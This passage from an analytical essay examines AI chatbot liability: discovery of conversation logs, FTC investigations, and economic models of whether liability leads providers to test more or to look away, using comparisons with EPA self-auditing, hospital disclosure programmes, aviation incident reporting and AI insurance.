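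The parties then argued over how many conversations the publishers could see. The publishers had wanted 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, finding that these steps adequately protected users' privacy.

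A similar sample could be very valuable in an injury case. If one conversation in a million contained advice to combine ibuprofen with a blood thinner, 20 million conversations would contain about 20 examples, enough to prove the fault was real and to estimate roughly how common it was. The irrelevant conversations would also be useful because they supply the total number of conversations, which incident reports lack. But a sample of separate conversations cannot show what a user told the chatbot weeks earlier. A judge might also allow less disclosure in a case about one patient than in a copyright dispute about the whole service.

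### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

Regulators can demand records before anyone files a lawsuit. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

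The 2026 inquiry is more serious for the companies. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC was examining possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC has announced no charges.

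The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it would compare monitoring records with the company's public claims, much as the state attorneys general would. Federal law generally protects the confidentiality of documents that companies hand over in these investigations, so an injured person will probably not see them. If the inquiry ends in a settlement, the published complaint and order may be more useful to that person. FTC orders often last 20 years, and in privacy cases they have required regular outside assessments, which would create new records for later claimants to seek.

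### Cases that leave no record

*Benavides* is the only one of these disputes to have reached a verdict, so there is very little evidence of how juries treat the records of AI systems. In that case and in Tumbler Ridge, the records mainly help to prove what the system detected or what the company knew. Causation remains open to argument in every case, even those with complete logs, because logs don't record how the user decided what to do.

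The published cases are also a poor sample of what goes wrong. The Raines say they would never have learned of ChatGPT's role if they had not searched their son's devices. Other families may be unable to unlock the phone, or their relative may have deleted the chats. Lawyers who are paid only if they win choose cases with severe injuries and shocking transcripts, and they put the worst passages in the complaint. A patient who got bad advice, had a bleed and recovered may find no lawyer willing to pay for experts. The number of lawsuits against OpenAI is therefore almost useless as a measure of how often ChatGPT harms people.

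Settlements also make the known cases less representative. A company has most reason to settle when its own documents would embarrass it at trial, so the most revealing records may be the least likely to become public. Tesla settled two California suits over other Autopilot crashes within weeks of the Benavides verdict, and Character Technologies settled before any jury saw its files. Many weak claims also never reach trial, because judges dismiss them or claimants give up. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that disputes mostly reach trial when both sides think they might win, so the share of verdicts for claimants is a bad guide to the merits of all claims.

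Rulings on secrecy can correct some of this. Because Judge Corley refused to seal the Tumbler Ridge logs, most of them should be public even if the parties settle before trial. But a settlement could still keep the internal messages about whether to call the police secret.

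## Whether liability makes providers look harder or look away

In the early 1990s the brewer Coors reviewed emissions at its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. It told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), officials would never have known about the problem without the company's review. Many American firms took the case as a warning against auditing themselves too closely.

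AI providers could draw the same lesson from the suits against OpenAI and Tesla, where much of the evidence exists only because the companies monitored their products. Cost and competitive pressure, which experts described to Rao and colleagues, are further reasons not to monitor. In *Dowling*, Judge Hall doubted that the risk of disclosure would stop companies from reviewing safety. Economists have tried to work out when that risk does stop them.

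### A test that costs $1 million

Suppose a provider can test its chatbot for $1 million. There is a 10% chance that the chatbot has a defect, which would cost $5 million to fix and would cause $50 million in harm if left unfixed. The test always finds the defect, and nobody can fix it without finding it first. Society should want the test, because it saves an expected $4.5 million (10% of the difference between the harm and the cost of the fix).

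Whether the provider wants it depends on the law. The table assumes that every injured person sues and that the provider fixes any defect it finds.

| Rule | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Negligence, counting only what the provider knew | $0 | $1.5 million | No |
| Negligence, counting what it should have known | $5 million | $1.5 million | Yes |

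Under strict liability, a provider that doesn't test has a 10% chance of paying $50 million. One that tests pays $1 million for the test and has a 10% chance of paying $5 million for the fix. If negligence required actual knowledge, the provider could avoid all liability by not testing. If negligence also covers what the provider should have known, a court will ask whether a reasonable company would have run a $1 million test that saves $4.5 million on average, and the provider will lose.

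Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, reached the same results in general form. Strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about risks, and so does negligence if courts expect companies to have done the worthwhile tests. Other versions of negligence can lead to too much testing or too little.

Actual negligence law resembles the last row of the table. But a court has to decide after the injury which tests a reasonable provider would have run, and there is no accepted standard for testing chatbots. If the provider thinks there is only a one in four chance that a court would have expected this test, not testing costs it $1.25 million on average, less than the $1.5 million for testing.

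### When few injured people sue

Many people harmed by a chatbot will never suspect that it harmed them, and others will lack the evidence to win a claim. The next table shows the effect of lowering the chance that the provider has to pay for the harm. It applies to strict liability and to negligence based on what the provider should have known.

| Chance of having to pay | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Cheapest choice |
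|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million | $1.5 million | Test, and fix any defect |
| 40% | $2 million | $1.5 million | Test, and fix any defect |
| 20% | $1 million | $1.5 million | Don't test, but fix a defect that turns up by chance |
| 5% | $0.25 million | $1.25 million | Don't test, and don't fix |

Testing no longer saves the provider money when the chance falls below 30%. Below 10%, the provider would save money by leaving even a known defect in place, because the expected claims would cost less than the $5 million fix. If the provider is liable only for defects it actually knows about, testing never saves it money, whatever the chance.

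The example so far assumes that testing does not affect the provider's chance of having to pay. Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that it usually does, because an investigation produces documents that a court can demand and employees who can testify. This would matter little if every fault were worth fixing, because a provider that fixes a fault before anyone is hurt has nothing to pay for. But suppose there is also a 20% chance of a second fault, which causes $20 million in harm and would cost $30 million to remove, perhaps because the chatbot would have to refuse many useful questions. Suppose also that the provider has to pay 40% of the time if it has not tested, and 80% of the time if claimants can get its test results.

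Under strict liability, the provider now pays $4.7 million on average if it tests and $3.6 million if it doesn't. It will therefore choose not to test, although testing would still leave society $3.5 million better off. Injuries that have already happened also discourage testing, because no fix can undo them. A provider that searches two years of old conversations for dangerous advice about medicines may mainly find people it owes compensation.

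A negligence rule removes part of this problem, because a company is not negligent if fixing a fault would cost more than the harm the fault causes. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that another part remains. If regulators set fines so that companies that investigate expect to pay exactly for the harm they cause, companies that don't investigate expect to pay less, because regulators catch them less often. Shavell's more favourable result for strict liability depends on assuming that investigating does not make a claim more likely to succeed.

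### The case for strict liability

Strict liability has an advantage over negligence because ignorance is no defence and the court doesn't have to guess which tests a careful company would have run.

The main objection is that liability gives a provider a reason to test only if it is likely to face a successful claim and able to pay it. A provider worth $10 million can lose no more than that, so a 10% chance of a $50 million claim costs it $1 million on average instead of $5 million, and it saves money by skipping any testing that costs more than $1 million. Many firms that build products on other companies' models are small. Higher damages can make up for a low chance of being sued, at least for large companies. If one injured person in five wins a claim, awarding five times the harm would restore the incentive. But nobody knows the true fraction for chatbots, and very large awards would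 push more small companies into bankruptcy.

### Requiring companies to publish what they find

A duty to publish risks can also discourage testing. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never tested.

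Suppose products are equally likely to cause an average of $2 or $10 in harm per customer, half of the companies test, and those that find $2 disclose it. The silent companies are then the untested ones, whose products cause $6 of harm on average, and those that tested and found $10. Customers who understand this will expect about $7.33 of harm from a silent company. This is unfair to the untested companies, and it benefits a company that knows its true figure is $10.

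If the law makes companies publish everything they learn, they can't hide bad results, so a test is worth less to them and fewer will test. Customers therefore see every result, but from fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not identify a simple condition that decides which. The same is true under negligence, because companies in the model always take enough care to avoid liability. Under strict liability the choice makes no difference, since customers expect full compensation and don't care how dangerous the product is.

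Patients do care, however, because money cannot fully make up for a serious bleed. They can also protect themselves, for example by asking a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that when customers can take precautions, a strictly liable company may want to publish even bad news, so that customers take the right ones.

They also point out that the conflict would disappear if the government could decide exactly what companies must test, but in practice regulators know too little to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Article 72 of the EU AI Act leaves providers of high-risk systems to write their own monitoring plans, so a provider could formally comply and still avoid the tests most likely to embarrass it.

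### What companies reported to the EPA

The best evidence on whether leniency encourages companies to look for their own violations comes from pollution regulation. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct them. Its fines recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule and add a punishment for the seriousness of the violation. The EPA waives the whole punishment if the company found the violation through systematic audits, reported it within 21 days and corrected it within 60, as long as it caused no serious harm and was not part of a pattern.

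Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared 137 cases under this policy, which covered about 3,400 violations, with the EPA's ordinary cases from 1994 to 1999. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17% of the ordinary ones. The average fine for self-reported violations was $5,674 per violation before any reduction, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. In one of the largest self-reported cases, the telephone company GTE had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

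The structure of the fines may explain this pattern. Let p be the chance that the EPA would discover the violation anyway, and x the share of the fine that is punishment. A company that reports pays only the remaining share, 1 − x. A company that stays silent expects to pay p times the whole fine. Reporting therefore pays only if:

x > 1 − p

If the EPA has a 10% chance of finding a violation, confessing saves the company money only when punishment makes up more than 90% of the fine. That is common for paperwork failures, which save a company little money. In GTE's case the EPA waived $2.38 million and recovered $52,264, so 98% of the fine was punishment. A factory that saved millions by not replacing its filters would have much less to gain from confessing. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that some companies may have confessed to small violations to draw attention away from larger ones,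 or kept quiet about emissions for fear of private lawsuits. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. The data also leave out faults that companies found and quietly fixed, so the policy may have encouraged more useful auditing than the reports suggest.

*Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 violators that did not. It found that large companies were more likely to use the policy, again mostly for failures to report, but found no sign that inspections encouraged them to use it. Short and Toffel concluded in a 2008 article that inspections did encourage companies to use it.

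*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports more favourable results. Companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less. This does not prove that the policy caused the improvement, because companies that volunteer may already have been trying harder. In the paper's 2008 working version, the effects appeared among facilities with clean records but not among those with poor ones.

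A similar policy for AI would probably attract even more trivial reports. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, but nobody outside the provider can see most of a chatbot's conversations. With the chance of detection, p, close to zero, a provider gains from reporting a serious fault only if the law waives nearly everything the provider would otherwise pay.

### Safe harbours for providers that monitor

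A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets set conditions. The argument for one is that a provider that monitors properly pays for the monitoring and produces evidence for claims against itself, while a careless competitor does neither. With a safe harbour, providers would also know in advance how much monitoring is enough.

A provider may do only what the rule rewards. In the first example, suppose the law protected any provider that ran the $1 million test. The provider could then ignore a defect the test found, because fixing it would cost another $5 million and save the provider nothing. Its users would suffer the $50 million in harm without compensation. To prevent this, the law would have to protect only providers that also fixed the defect, and even then anyone injured before the fix would go uncompensated.

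The EPA's policy avoids this by waiving only the punishment. A similar rule for AI could protect providers from regulators' fines and punitive damages, but not from ordinary compensation. That would be fairer to injured people, but it would not solve the problem in the second example, where compensation alone was enough to make the provider look away.

Pfaff and Sanchirico prefer to make companies that did not investigate pay more. Suppose courts eased the burden of proof against a provider that had not tested, so that it also had to pay 80% of the time. Not testing would then cost it $7.2 million on average, compared with $4.7 million for testing, and injured people would lose nothing. The EU already presumes a defect when a defendant fails to hand over required evidence, but this covers only evidence that exists. Extending the presumption to providers that never collected basic safety data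 seems better than a safe harbour. Lawmakers would still have to define "basic safety data", or providers would run whichever cheap test satisfied the rule.

### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Doctors have long worried that admitting an error would invite a lawsuit. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients when an internal investigation had found an error, and offering them compensation. If the investigation found no error, the health system explained why and defended any claim. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007.

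| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospital's revenue. Paid claims also fell, from about 53 a year to 32. The hospital may have been making fewer mistakes, or its explanations may have persuaded some patients not to pursue a claim.

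The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. Kachalia and colleagues therefore claim only that the hospital was able to introduce the programme without raising its costs, not that the programme caused the drop. Later research is mostly encouraging. The review *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* lists four studies of similar measures that looked at claims. Three reported fewer claims, and the fourth had no clear result. Some evidence also supports protecting the apology itself. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Ho and Liu that found malpractice payments were 13% lower in states where claimants cannot use a doctor's apology as evidence.

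Even so, Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that 25 years of experience have shown how difficult it is to make honesty routine after an error. People tend to play down what went wrong and hope that it will be forgotten.

The Michigan results give some reason to doubt that candour always leads to more lawsuits, but a chatbot provider is in a different position. A hospital usually knows which patient it harmed, and its admission concerns that patient. A provider that admits to a faulty update gives evidence to everyone who used that version, and may not know which of them were harmed. Michigan also employed its doctors and owned the company that insured them, so one organisation could investigate, apologise and pay. In the clinic example, the model's developer, the chatbot's provider and the clinic would each have a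 reason to wait for the others to admit fault.

### Confidential reporting, from pilots to providers

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

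The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names before sharing what they learn. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

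NASA's reporting scheme has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust it but much weaker evidence that it prevents crashes. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning systems have also improved, and no country ran a controlled trial.

The best argument for a neutral body that collects reports of AI faults is that the same fault often appears in several companies' chatbots. A provider that found one could warn its competitors through this body without publicly admitting the fault. Engineers could also report problems that their managers would prefer to ignore.

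Confidentiality could hide evidence from the people who were hurt. Lawmakers can limit this by protecting the report but not the logs, test results and messages behind it. Providers might then report less than pilots do. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take, but a provider also fears claims from thousands of users, which a regulator cannot waive. Confidential reporting therefore seems best suited to near misses, where nobody yet has a claim. The body that receives the reports should also be separate from the one that imposes fines, but the EU has not separated these roles for the AI Office.

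### Insurance priced on monitoring

Insurance can weaken or strengthen a provider's reasons to test. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) analyses how this effect depends on what the insurer can observe. In the first example, there was a 10% chance of $50 million in harm. An insurer that cannot tell whether a provider tests might charge everyone $5 million, so the provider would save nothing by testing. An insurer that can check could charge the full $5 million only to providers that do not test. Since testing and fixing cost $1.5 million on average, a provider that tests would be up to $3.5 million better off.

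Insurance is attractive as a policy mainly because the insurer has its own money at stake, can require providers to make changes at each renewal, and does not have to wait for legislators to agree on a standard. If the law also made insurance compulsory, small providers could no longer rely on being too poor to be worth suing.

Some insurers began to work this way in 2025. Armilla, a Canadian firm, launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A chatbot that was 85% accurate from the start would not qualify, so a provider needs good monitoring data to prove the fall. The start-up AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and independent tests.

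Larger insurers, by contrast, mostly moved toward excluding AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Standard clauses from Verisk, whose wording many American insurers use, took effect in January 2026. They let insurers exclude injuries arising from generative AI from ordinary business liability cover.

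These exclusions point to the main weakness of the idea. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, most of which happen independently. They have hardly any court awards for chatbot injuries to learn from, and one bad update could injure users of hundreds of insured businesses on the same day. Until insurers have better data, a discount for monitoring will be partly guesswork, and providers may earn it by buying dashboards they don't use.

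Better data would have to come from providers, who may hesitate to share it with insurers because a claimant could try to obtain the insurer's file, which would contain another dated account of what the provider knew. But if a provider conceals a known fault when it applies for cover, the insurer may later refuse to pay.
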